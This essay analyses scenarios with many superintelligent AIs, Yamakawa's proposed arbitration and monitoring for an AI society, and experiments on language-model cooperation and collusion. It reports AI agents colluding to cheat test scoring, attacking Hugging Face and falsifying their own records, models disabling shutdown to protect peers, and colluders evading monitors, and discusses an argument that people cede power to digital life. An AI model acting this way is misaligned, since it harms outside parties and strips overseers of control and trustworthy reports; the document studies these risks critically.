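Many AIs could together amount to one power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be one. He thought one could also form if all advanced agents came to hold the same values. A million AIs with the same goals might therefore be a singleton, and the society of agents with common goals that Yamakawa described in 2019 could come close to being one.

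Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw a benefit in this, because a singleton could stop arms races and other destructive competition, which independent powers may be unable to do. He also saw that if the singleton turned bad, the whole civilisation would turn bad with it and no neighbour would be left to help.

A multipolar world has no such agency, and people could do badly in it even without a war. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, considers a world where machines can cheaply replace workers, governments regulate little and property rights remain strong. Wages would probably fall to about the price of a machine substitute, perhaps too little to live on, while the owners of capital became very rich. The summary also reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects smart machines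 to keep creating work for people who serve the newly wealthy. Even then, most people's prospects would depend on what the wealthy wanted to buy.

In an ecosystem, agents also need one another. An AI that makes computer chips loses if the AI that supplies its electricity fails, whereas a state may gain from the ruin of a rival. Interdependence gives agents a reason for restraint that the existence of several powers alone does not.

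But this reason doesn't follow from Takahashi's six constraints. He wrote that an ecosystem of superintelligences differs from a multipolar world only in that no member can gain a decisive advantage. He expected interdependence to develop separately, because autonomous machines would be useful enough to spread through the whole economy. That is a plausible forecast about commerce, but companies also look for second suppliers to avoid depending on one.

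### Inoue's forms of government

Misaki Inoue, an independent researcher, made the case for the ecosystem more directly at the Singapore workshop of January 2026. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* classifies the three scenarios as Aristotle classified governments, by how many rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves.

| Scenario | Rulers | For the common good | For the rulers |
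|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruler | One | Philosopher king or monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity or timocracy | Mob rule |

Aristotle defined a polity as government by the many in everyone's interest, and a timocracy is a similar government in which citizens need some property to take part. Inoue thought a single ruler could become a philosopher king if alignment succeeded. The few rulers of a multipolar world would probably become an oligarchy, because cooperation among competitors with so much at stake was "theoretically possible but highly improbable". Inoue judged the ecosystem arguably the most desirable and promising of the three, reasoning that superintelligences would work to keep the network stable if its collapse threatened their own goals.

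Inoue also described three ways an ecosystem could decline into mob rule. Agents might prefer quick gains to long-term stability. They might exhaust a shared resource because each one gained by taking more. Or one faulty AI might spread its errors through the network until many others failed. The first two are serious problems for the argument about stability, because an agent can want the network to survive and still leave the work of maintaining it to others.

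The favourable verdict depends mostly on the assumption of mutual dependence, from which Inoue inferred that the many rulers would take account of the common good. But this leaves open who belongs to the community whose good counts. Aristotle's own city had slaves, who had no share in its government. A society of superintelligences could likewise be an excellent polity for its members and still exclude people. This is more worrying because Inoue's paper begins with the claim that advanced AIs will try to control people to remove a source of uncertainty.

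### Are people safe if the AIs need one another?

If one superintelligence runs power stations, another makes chips and a third repairs machines, each needs the other two and so has a good reason to protect them. But their dependence on each other gives them no reason to protect people if they don't need people as well.

Now suppose that only human technicians can keep the chip factory running. All three AIs then depend on people, two of them indirectly, so a single indispensable job could protect some people from the whole network. But it would protect only as many people as the job required, and it wouldn't ensure that they were well treated. Yamakawa noted in 2023 that an AI that still needed human labour might use propaganda or threats to get it. The protection could also end if machines came to do the job more cheaply, as engines replaced most of the horses once essential to transport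 and farming.

In Takahashi's definition of the ecosystem, people also depend on the AIs. He wrote that human activities would depend on the network so heavily that nobody could shut it down, just as nobody can shut down the Internet or the power grid today. This makes people less safe, because they lose the option of switching the AIs off.

Yamakawa's flowchart of November 2023 separates peace among AIs from the fate of humanity. He assumed that a society of superintelligences could maintain its own hardware and live peacefully without human help, and then sorted the future into five worlds:

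- The present roughly continues, because people avoid or control superintelligence and also avoid other catastrophes.
- A disaster overwhelms humanity, whether superintelligence causes it or something else does.
- A superintelligence protects life, including people, and enables it to develop.
- A superintelligence leads humanity to a gentle extinction in order to reduce suffering, and itself survives.
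- All life ends for the same reason, including the superintelligence.

Human choices and abilities decide the early branches, such as whether people stop the race to build superintelligence. After that, the outcome depends on whether the superintelligence cares about life on Earth, whether it tries to reduce suffering by reducing life, and whether it then takes on the task of continuing. Yamakawa considered only the continued present and the protective superintelligence relatively desirable. He added that people in the protective world might come to feel like animals in a zoo.

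In Yamakawa's flowchart, AIs can live at peace with one another while humanity dies out. Three of the five worlds are bad, but the flowchart gives no probabilities, so this doesn't show that a bad result is likely. None of the branches depends on how many superintelligences there are.

Having more superintelligences may even add to the danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive several human-controlled superintelligences if the number is small, such as a handful held by a few governments. Yamakawa similarly worries that a growing number of actors can destroy everyone. But additional AIs can also help with defence. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that a well-behaved majority could contain one rogue AI if defence is about as easy as attack, but that a single rogue could do immense damage if attack is much easier.

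Takahashi's organisation, ALIGN, has started to approach the question mathematically. In his 2024 slides, he listed a project to find out whether stable solutions exist in systems of people, AI and superintelligence, and under what conditions. The researchers planned to analyse variational free energy, roughly a measure of how poorly a system's internal model fits what the system observes. The paper was still in preparation at the time. If they found a stable solution, they would still have to show that people do well in it, since a dictatorship can also be stable.

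### The race in 2025 and 2026

A single ruler is more likely if one developer gets far ahead, but recent evidence suggests the leading developers are close together. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. It also cites 2025 data from the programming tool Cursor, in which the top model changed nearly every month. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* names only OpenAI and Anthropic as defining the course of AI, but describes the contest between them as "too close to call".

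A short lead would still matter if AI systems improved themselves quickly enough. For that to happen, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the leader must be able to double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. The essay estimates that training a successor takes three to six months, so a developer two or three months ahead would not finish training one before its rivals reached the level it started from. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that an AI powerful enough to dominate rivals with today's systems might not dominate rivals only slightly behind it.

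These arguments make a single ruler less likely but don't rule one out. AIs might learn new skills without lengthy retraining, and the leader might sabotage its rivals with a cyberattack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could use threats or military force to stop all other AI programmes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also takes the possibility seriously, but warns that at most one party could win and that humanity might lose control of AI.

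If no AI wins quickly, the weaker ones have a reason to join forces against the strongest. The essay on monotheism supports this with multiplayer strategy games, where players regularly form coalitions against a leader. Games are limited evidence, because most reward only relative power. The essay acknowledges that in the real world, the AIs could instead agree to share resources in proportion to their strength. People would get little from such a bargain if they had little strength.

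The number of agents can also be misleading, because a million agents may amount to ten independent powers, or to one. Many of them may be copies of one model that behave alike. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo spoke of a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds". Many agents may also work for the same person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them to seize power.

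There are also signs of greater variety. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) disputes the common view that one company will develop AGI, even if progress is rapid. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* suggests that countries such as Japan could rely on software that combines several models, checks them and substitutes one for another. This would make a country less vulnerable to losing any one supplier. But because each model would be easier to replace, the added variety would not create the mutual need that is supposed to keep an ecosystem peaceful.

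On this evidence, the multipolar scenario is the closest of the four to the present situation, with a few companies and states as the rival powers. The upper-bound scenario looks much less likely than it did in 2018, now that coding agents can carry out long tasks with little guidance. Takahashi's full ecosystem has not arrived, because AIs still depend on people far more than on one another. People build the chip factories, operate the power stations and repair the machines. This dependence gives people some protection, but will shrink as companies automate those jobs.

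## How could a society of AI agents keep the peace?

A world of many superintelligences would have no single ruler, but its members could go to war, and people might not survive the fighting. In his 2019 paper, "Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society", Yamakawa considered how a large group of AI agents could settle their disputes without human help. The paper appeared in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, whose editors were mainly interested in coordination among people, such as agreements that would let AI developers slow down when safety required it.

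His further aim was peace among people, which he doubted they could achieve by their own efforts. He imagined a society of AIs that would observe what individuals and groups value, provide them with benefits, arbitrate their conflicts, and persuade and educate them. He named three conditions for this to work:

- The AI system operates continuously and remains stable.
- It has a way of intervening in human societies that keeps the peace, based on a common value or values.
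- All of human society can agree on at least a minimum common value.

The paper examines only the condition about stability. Yamakawa did not design a method of intervention, and he only suggested the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as candidates for the common value. Those goals include both affordable energy and an end to hunger, so a country that wants to dam a river for electricity and a neighbour that needs the water for its farms could both appeal to them. An arbiter would need to know which goal matters more, and governments have not agreed on that. Even if all its arguments are right, the paper shows only that AIs could keep the peace among themselves, not among people.

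### Sending agents to another planet

Yamakawa began with a case in which conflict can't arise. A single program tests many settings to find the one that scores highest in a game. The settings compete for computer time in a sense, but none of them has a goal of its own, and the program alone decides what to test next.

He then imagined agents that do have goals of their own. In his scenario, people send a group of self-reproducing agents to an unknown planet to make it habitable for human settlers, who will come later. Each "intelligent agent" is an autonomous member of the AI society with a body that can sense, move and handle objects. He chose this science-fiction setting because it simplifies the causes of human conflict and readers have no personal history there to bias them. He also thought everyone could readily agree on the mission.

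Each agent has to carry the common goal with it and decide for itself how to pursue it, instead of relying on a central computer. An agent in the path of a landslide has to respond to what is in front of it with its own limited processing power. Accidents will also destroy some of the agents' bodies, so the group is more likely to survive if its members are far apart and each can work alone.

Factories build new agents from design specifications, so an agent need not resemble the ones that produced it. Its body matters less than its software, which the society can store, copy and restart in another body.

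Conflict begins when agents divide the common goal into smaller ones. To make the planet habitable, one agent might grow algae to produce breathable air, and the algae need water. Another agent with the same goal might run a factory for spare parts, which needs water for cooling. Yamakawa called each agent's network of sub-goals its "local values". These depend on the agent's body, tasks and surroundings, and they change as it learns.

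Some sub-goals arise in every agent. An agent has a reason to keep its local values stable, because it would finish nothing if it kept changing its plans, and to protect its body, because it would be of little use if it often broke down. Most goals end when the agent achieves them or judges them impossible, but survival, resources and knowledge remain useful as long as the agent exists. This is instrumental convergence in a society that people designed for cooperation, and Yamakawa warned that these sub-goals sometimes become far too dominant.

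He expected agents to be less attached to their software, because the society can restart a stored program and give it time to catch up. But the society would not restart a program that was no longer useful, and an agent that expected never to run again would have a reason to resist storage, since its sub-goals would go unfinished. It would accept storage only if it valued those sub-goals purely as means to the common goal.

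The agents then form groups. Agents of the same design probably have similar goals, and agents in similar surroundings tend to have similar interests, so similar agents find it easier to trust one another. Their teams have fewer disputes and divide work more efficiently. Members therefore survive more often, and the team's survival becomes another sub-goal. However, a uniform team is vulnerable when the environment changes.

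Different teams have different local values but need the same limited resources. Their members start to favour one another and to ignore or block outsiders. Even if the teams never go to war, they put more and more resources into attack and defence, which leaves less for the mission. This happens even though no agent is malicious and all of them still have the same ultimate goal. The argument is plausible because departments of the same company often behave this way over budgets. But it is a thought experiment, and Yamakawa didn't simulate such a society or measure how often its groups would fight.

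### Why a common goal is not enough

Yamakawa thought the agents would be at peace if each could believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals". A goal is socially acceptable if it contributes to the common goals and does not, in practice, conflict with any other agent's local values. To reach this state, agents must commit to such goals, tell one another their goals and understand what they are told. He identified obstacles in communication, comprehension and computation.

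When the communication network fails, as it sometimes will, the agents face the same limit as the scattered copies of one agent that Takahashi described. According to the CAP theorem in computer science, they can't guarantee both an immediate answer and agreement. Agents that must keep working through a failure will learn of other agents' goals late, so two agents could plan to use the same water.

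Agents may also understand the same message differently, because they have different bodies, knowledge and abilities. If the message is to protect a lake, an agent that studies microbes might keep all machinery away from it, while an agent that builds dams might bring in machinery to strengthen the shore.

Even agents that communicate and understand perfectly must still find the conflicts among their goals, which takes a lot of computation. As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose that 1,000 agents have 10 sub-goals each. That makes 10,000 sub-goals, and the number of pairs is

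10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000,

or about 50 million. If predicting whether two sub-goals will clash takes one second, 1,000 agents sharing the work equally would need about 14 hours. With ten times as many agents, there would be a hundred times as many pairs, and each agent's share would take nearly six days. By then many of the sub-goals would have changed.

Checking plans in pairs can also miss conflicts. If a well yields 100 tonnes of water a day and three agents each plan to take 40, any two plans are compatible, but all three together exceed the supply. Agents can reduce the work by checking only the plans of agents that share a resource with them, but they may then miss a project's unexpected effects far away.

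### Arbitration and emergency stops

Yamakawa proposed a distributed goal management system, in which agents monitor, arbitrate and correct one another's sub-goals. He based it on multi-agent planning, a field in which researchers have, since the early 1990s, studied how several agents can coordinate their plans. He thought the system was feasible but acknowledged that many technical problems remained.

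In an ordinary dispute, a third agent arbitrates. It estimates how important and valid each side's sub-goals are from how consistent they are with the common goals and how much they contribute to them. Both sides must accept the ruling. If an agent's local values no longer fit the common goals and it can't correct those values itself, another agent calculates new sub-goals and assigns them to it.

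Because arbitration takes time, the system also has emergency powers. Some agents monitor the local values of many others, and every agent checks its own. If either check finds a dangerous or questionable sub-goal, the system can suspend the actions based on it or temporarily shut down the agent that holds it. Yamakawa compared this to safety design in aviation. He also wanted the system to assign tasks according to what each agent can understand, since an agent can't judge a dispute it doesn't understand.

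A dispute over water shows how these functions might work together. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A well yields 100 tonnes a day. The agent that grows algae asks for 70 tonnes and the agent that runs the parts factory asks for 60, which is 30 tonnes more than the well can supply.

1. The system chooses an arbiter that understands both algae and factories, and passes over an agent that has only ever mapped rocks.
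2. The arbiter finds that the algae will die with less than 50 tonnes and that the factory will have to close with less than 30. Both contribute to making the planet habitable, so it grants these amounts first.
3. It estimates that the remaining 20 tonnes would do more for the mission as extra algae than as a larger stock of spare parts. The algae grower gets 70 tonnes and the factory gets 30.
4. If the factory agent starts pumping 60 tonnes before the ruling, a monitor suspends its pump.

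For this to work, the agents need only a common goal by which the arbiter can compare their claims, even if they dislike each other or have different local values. This is the strongest part of Yamakawa's proposal. Two countries in a similar dispute often have no such goal, because each puts the welfare of its own citizens first.

### Why the agents should not vote

Yamakawa thought that settling disputes by majority vote made no sense for agents that can copy themselves. If 600 of 1,000 agents opposed a plan, the other 400 could win the vote by making 201 copies. The society could give the votes to bodies instead, which are harder to copy, but he observed that perhaps a body has no opinion. The software running in it would decide its vote.

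Yamakawa also thought that agents with common goals have less need to vote. Human voters often have different interests, and giving everyone an equal vote is a way to treat those interests fairly. The agents only have to find out which plan would contribute most to the goals they share. He wanted agents with varied experience and abilities to propose many plans, predict the effects of each as accurately as possible and choose the best.

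His objection to counting copies is right, but a vote among agents that judge independently could still help them find the best plan. If three independent arbiters are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if they are copies that always make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 10% of the time. The society would need to know how independent its agents are, which is hard to tell if many of them come from the same factory design.

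### If an agent lies or an arbiter is wrong

Yamakawa assumed that designers had programmed every agent to act in good faith and never pretend, lie or betray. Suppose instead that the factory agent falsely claims the factory will have to close if it gets less than 50 tonnes of water. The arbiter grants 50 tonnes to each side, and the factory gets 20 tonnes that would have done more good if used to grow algae. The dispute still ends peacefully, but the factory agent has gained by lying, which gives other agents a reason to lie too.

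The arbiter might also be biased, mistaken or in league with one of the parties. Yamakawa did not explain who would choose or correct it. Another agent could review its rulings, but that agent would need a reviewer too. Human courts face the same problem and manage it imperfectly with appeals, published reasons and judges who have no stake in the case. An AI society could copy these methods, though every agent has local values and so may have a stake.

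The paper also assumes that the common goal is fixed and correct. If the designers defined a habitable planet by its temperature and oxygen but forgot that its dust was poisonous, an agent that asked for water to settle the dust would lose every arbitration, because its project would contribute nothing to the official goal. The society would be orderly and efficient, but the settlers would die. In their 2025 paper on machine ethics, Yamakawa and his co-authors objected to fixing values in advance because human values change. The same objection applies to his 2019 model.

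### Arbitration among selfish agents

Researchers can now test parts of the proposal on language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model like those behind chatbots to choose their actions. These agents are not superintelligent and most of the experiments are simple games, but the results are relevant to Yamakawa's assumptions.

The best evidence for arbitration comes from agents with no common goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

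In some versions, the players could let a mediator decide for them, knowing its plan in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who defects without delegating then gets 1 point instead of 2, so even a selfish player should delegate. The researchers also tested repeated play, reputations, and contracts under which players paid one another for particular actions.

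They put the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most, except in the reputation games, where this calculation wasn't possible.

| Arrangement | Average in a mixed population | After users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
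| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation based on the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation that includes earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement such as a mediator or a contract, the newer models defected almost every time. Mediators and contracts restored most of the lost cooperation, so Yamakawa's emphasis on a third party looks sensible. The switching calculation is also encouraging, because competition made the models more cooperative when a good arrangement was in place, although it made them less cooperative when there was none.

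The results also support his concern about comprehension. GPT-4o, the oldest model, earned only 0.24 on this scale with a mediator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.86. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o identified delegating as its best choice but still chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. More information did not always help, since models cooperated less when they also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners.

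But this experiment only partly tests Yamakawa's arbiter. Its software always carried out the mediator's published plan, so the players never faced a corrupt or mistaken mediator. They also knew the exact payoffs, whereas the arbiter on the planet has to estimate what 20 tonnes of water are worth. The researchers also proved that universal defection remains stable under every arrangement they studied, so a mediator makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

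Another experiment, *Institutional AI* (2026), compared written rules with enforced ones in simulated markets. Agents chose how much to produce and could collude by dividing the market so that each left the others' products alone. A ban on collusion in the agents' instructions worked less well than a system that enforced the rules while the market was running and kept a log that nobody could rewrite. This supports Yamakawa's decision to give his society monitors and compulsory rulings, since agents may not keep to a goal just because it is written into all of them.

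### Collusion in a group with a common goal

The agents on Yamakawa's planet want the same thing, so they may have less reason to cheat than players in a prisoner's dilemma. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues studied groups much more like his in *Colosseum* (2026). They gave agents a joint task, such as transferring hospital patients, allocating software jobs or scheduling meetings, and could calculate the best result the group could have achieved. They gave two of the agents a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, to see whether the pair would gain at the expense of the rest.

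The pair's advantage over the other agents increased in 11 of the 19 models tested. That count alone is weak evidence that agents collude without prompting, because it includes increases of any size. About half of the models would show an increase by chance even if the private channel had no effect. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so even a real advantage might come from better coordination rather than secrecy.

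When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the pair's advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models. This shows that most of the models could betray the group if a designer, a hacker or a fault gave them the wrong goal, but not that they would choose to, since they were following instructions.

The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Another language model rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. When agents had the private channel but no instruction to collude, the rating rose by at least one point for only two models, even though more models gained an advantage. At other times, agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions. A monitor on Yamakawa's planet that only read what agents said about their goals would miss some offenders and accuse some innocent agents.

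In the hospital task, colluders also achieved their aims more reliably if one of them controlled the shared resources. When the researchers told such a coalition to damage the group even if the coalition also suffered, the group fell short of the best possible result by 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 normally. An arbiter that allocates a planet's water has similar control, so the society needs to watch its arbiters at least as closely as everyone else.

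Some evidence supports the proposal. Nakamura and colleagues found that collusion fell significantly when they audited the private channel or checked agents' claims against reliable information. In the water dispute, the arbiter could read the factory's meter instead of trusting the factory agent. But the tasks were short, most teams consisted of a single model, and the researchers knew in advance which agents might be colluding, which a real monitor would have to find out.

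### Could norms replace the arbiters?

A society that agreed on conventions would need fewer rulings. If every agent followed the rule that whoever reaches a well first may use it, many disputes over water would never reach an arbiter. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could form such conventions without a leader. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and none knew that it belonged to a group.

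The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. So agents can develop a common rule when each gains from following the same rule as its partner. A dispute over water is harder, because one agent may lose from a rule that benefits the other.

The conventions could also be biased even when the individual agents were not. In games with only two letters, agents with no memory chose each letter about equally often, but their groups agreed on one letter more often than the other. Testing each agent separately before sending it to the planet would miss this kind of bias, because it develops as the agents interact.

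A determined minority could overturn an established convention by always using the other letter. The minority needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the convention. In a group of 48 agents, 2% is a single agent. Informal norms can therefore have the same weakness Yamakawa saw in voting. An agent that can copy itself could produce a minority large enough to change the rules for everyone, so the society would still need someone to control copying.

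### Peace that leaves people out

Agents could be at peace with each other but not with people, a possibility that Yamakawa's later flowchart of five worlds allows. Under his 2019 definition, whether a goal is socially acceptable depends on whether it conflicts with other agents' local values, not people's, so people matter to the society only if its common goals mention them. In his thought experiment, the agents prepare the planet for human settlers because that is their mission, and they could be just as peaceful while preparing it for something else. The experiment also can't show how agents would treat people around them, because no people live on the planet yet.

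Yamakawa thought that advanced AIs could become comrades of humans. He cited a theory that people trust those who seem to share their stable goals and to have the ability and enthusiasm to pursue them. He suggested that people might raise AIs somewhat as they raise foster children. This upbringing would help if the AIs really learned the goals, but an AI could also seem to have them when it did not. He had assumed that the agents would be honest with each other, and this proposal would also need them to be honest with people.

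In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against the wishes of OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to cheat the automated scoring of their tests. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

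The agents developed some of the functions Yamakawa had wanted for his society. They assigned tasks to one another, and one coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They had conventions for claiming work, vetoing plans and telling others to wait or stop, though these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out. Some agents risked ruining their own test results so that the group could learn something. This cooperation let the group achieve things that METR thought its members could not have achieved alone. A more peaceful and better organised group could therefore have been more dangerous to outsiders.

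Many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's project and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Yamakawa counted on this kind of self-restraint, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active in the group for several hours when the attack began took part.

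The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale while harming people outside their group, even without being superintelligent. It did not test his management system, because nobody had given these agents trustworthy arbiters or a common goal that people had approved. The evidence about the agents' motives is also limited, because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the enormous records.

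Some of the agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although the cases it saw were small tests. The agents said they did this to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records. This is a serious problem for Yamakawa's proposal, because a monitor can't correct a dangerous sub-goal if the agent can make its records look harmless.

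His emergency powers would also depend on agents willing to shut one another down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested acted against its user's goals to protect another model, in some cases by disabling shutdown processes. Yamakawa later developed the idea of AIs that restrain harmful AIs into what he called an AI immune system, whose members would need to be willing to act against other AIs. An arbiter more loyal to other agents than to people could settle every water dispute fairly and still refuse to stop an agent that was poisoning the settlers' wells.

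## Would a digital society last longer than a biological one?

In *Life revolution scenario*, a 2023 preprint, Yamakawa and Matsuo argued that a society of digital life forms could last longer than one ruled by people. They called the transfer of power to such a society a "life revolution" and recommended that people help bring it about. Even if a society of AI agents avoided war, it could still use up its resources or collapse because of a fault that all its members shared.

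*Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024), a paper for a conference on robot ethics, reworks the first half of an earlier text. That text was written for a journal but withdrawn after what Yamakawa later described as careful consideration. The conference paper leaves out the second half, which was about how people might give up power.

Together, the papers claim that a well-designed digital society could stay peaceful and stable for a very long time, and recommend that people cede their dominance to it. Someone could accept the claim and still reject the recommendation, because the ability to outlast people does not by itself justify putting a society in charge.

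### What is supposed to survive

Yamakawa and Matsuo assumed that all life has one universal goal, the "survival of information". Everything in the universe tends towards disorder, and living things resist this by using energy to repair and copy their own structure, which they can do only if the information describing that structure survives. Yamakawa and Matsuo conceded that this doesn't prove that survival of information is life's goal. They adopted the assumption because they saw no promising alternative and wanted a goal that people, animals and AIs could all share. They expected that without a shared goal, the powerful would take resources from the weak.

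Even if evolution has pushed all life in this direction, people have no obligation to follow. Evolution also favours people who have as many surviving children as possible, but few people think that using contraception means misunderstanding the purpose of life. The choice of goal matters because, if only information has to survive, a future with detailed records of humanity but no living people could count as success.

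### Seventeen problems and their answers

The descriptive claim relies on a thinking-process diagram, a tool engineers use to study hazards and failures. The left side divides one large problem into smaller ones until they are concrete enough to solve. The right side matches each problem with a solution and combines the small solutions into larger ones until they answer the original problem. The problems are numbered K-1 to K-17 and the solutions S-1 to S-17.

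K-1 is the danger that the "technological rulers", the beings whose technology gives them the most power over other life, will destroy one another and the rest of life with them. At present, these rulers are people. The authors divided K-1 into rule by those who are not the wisest (K-2) and destructive competition among creatures that multiply exponentially (K-3). They divided these further into seven concrete problems and argued that digital technology answers each one.

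| Number | Problem for biological life | Digital answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | New brains and bodies come only from self-replication | Factories can build hardware to any design |
| 12 | Evolution tests designs only in living creatures that resemble their parents | Simulations can test very different designs |
| 13 | Only members of the same species share design data | The whole society can share it |
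| 14 | Unreliable communication breeds suspicion | Reliable communication supports trust |
| 15 | Brains have limited computing power | Computers are faster and can be enlarged |
| 16 | Intelligent individuals try to stay active all the time | Individuals can sleep until the society needs them |
| 17 | Life preserves genetic information by copying whole creatures | Data storage is cheap |

The branch about waste starts with death. The authors reasoned as follows:

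1. Nobody can restart a dead animal. An intelligent individual that wants to achieve anything therefore has a strong reason to stay alive, and it keeps using resources even when its activity contributes nothing to the survival of information (K-16).
2. Life also keeps its genetic information in living bodies, so a species has to maintain a great many nearly identical individuals (K-17 and K-10).
3. These individuals multiply for as long as resources last, and the result is waste (K-5).
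4. Waste intensifies the competition for what remains (K-3), and once the competitors have powerful enough weapons, they may destroy everything (K-1).

A digital society could store individuals and restart them when needed, as in Yamakawa's 2019 thought experiment (S-16). Stored data needs little energy (S-17), so the society can keep only the minimum number of individuals active (S-10). For example, it could store 950 of its 1,000 repair robots and wake them after an earthquake, whereas a town has to feed and house its firefighters between fires. The society would then use no more than it needed, a practice called "knowing contentment" (S-5). Most individuals would be dormant at any time. The active ones would manage the society's goals, look after the stored individuals or carry on science and technology.

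The wisdom branch (K-2) starts from the idea that rulers have to be intelligent enough to govern their technology. People can't improve their brains quickly, because a child's brain resembles its parents' and evolution can only try small changes. Digital life forms could design better hardware, test it in simulation and use the improved intelligence to design the next version.

The same constraint on offspring produces homogeneity (K-8). The authors thought that similar individuals work together less creatively, and that a digital society could build members with complementary skills.

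They traced conflict (K-4) to favouritism towards similar individuals, poor communication and too little computing power, much the same causes as in the 2019 thought experiment. They expected digital life forms to communicate and compute well enough to run the distributed goal management system that Yamakawa designed for his 2019 agents.

The 2023 version concluded that life would be more likely to survive in the long term if technological dominance passed from people to a digital society. In 2024 Yamakawa concluded that a properly designed digital society "has the potential to provide a foundation for sustainable support for human society". Both statements are about what could happen. The diagram supports the part about stability, but none of its 17 problems or solutions concerns the treatment of people, so it doesn't address whether a stable digital society would choose to support them.

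### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram begins with the problems of biological life, so a digital society does well in it. A fair comparison would also list the problems that only digital life has. For example, a fault in widely used software can disable millions of machines within minutes. Yamakawa and Matsuo accepted that a digital life form able to reproduce completely might have to be as large as a chip factory. Every bacterium carries what it needs to make another, but a society with only a few such factories could lose the ability to reproduce in a single disaster.

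Biological life is also less limited than the diagram suggests. Seeds and bacterial spores can lie dormant for years and then resume growing. Life has existed on Earth for more than three billion years, while no digital society has yet run for a day without human help. This doesn't answer the authors' main worry about rulers with weapons that could destroy the biosphere, but digital rulers would have those weapons too. Yamakawa acknowledged in 2024 that a digital society was not guaranteed to avoid extinction.

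Many of the solutions only remove an obstacle. Reliable communication keeps messages from getting garbled, but agents can still lie. Enough computing power lets an agent work out what would be best for the whole society, but the agent may not want to do it. The diagram shows that solutions could exist if the society were well designed, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone would adopt them.

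### Would the thrifty survive?

The most serious objection to the descriptive claim comes from the authors' own argument that biological creatures content with little can never become the majority, because greedy rivals overwhelm them. This seems to apply at least as well to software, which is much easier to copy than an animal. Suppose that one program in a population of a million copies itself once a day, as does every copy, while the number of other programs stays constant. After 20 days, the greedy program has more than a million copies and outnumbers all the rest. It needs computers to run on, so a society that controls its hardware could stop it, but only if the society noticed in time.

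Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, saw something like this on a small scale. They put language-model agents in a simulated landscape where the agents could gather energy and use 150 units of it to reproduce, but gave them no goal and no instruction to survive or multiply. With plentiful energy, the agents' numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps, and most reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy. The researchers ran this experiment only with GPT-4o-mini because such growth made it too expensive to try other models. Reproduction was on the list of available actions, so the agents may have assumed that they were supposed to use it. Still, the result shows that being digital doesn't by itself keep agents from replicating exponentially.

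When the researchers instead put two agents together with little energy and no way to find more, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. Judging by the percentages, each model probably had only about six trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These are older models, and the differences among them are probably more informative than any single figure. If some designs attack and others share, the long-term result depends on which designs spread.

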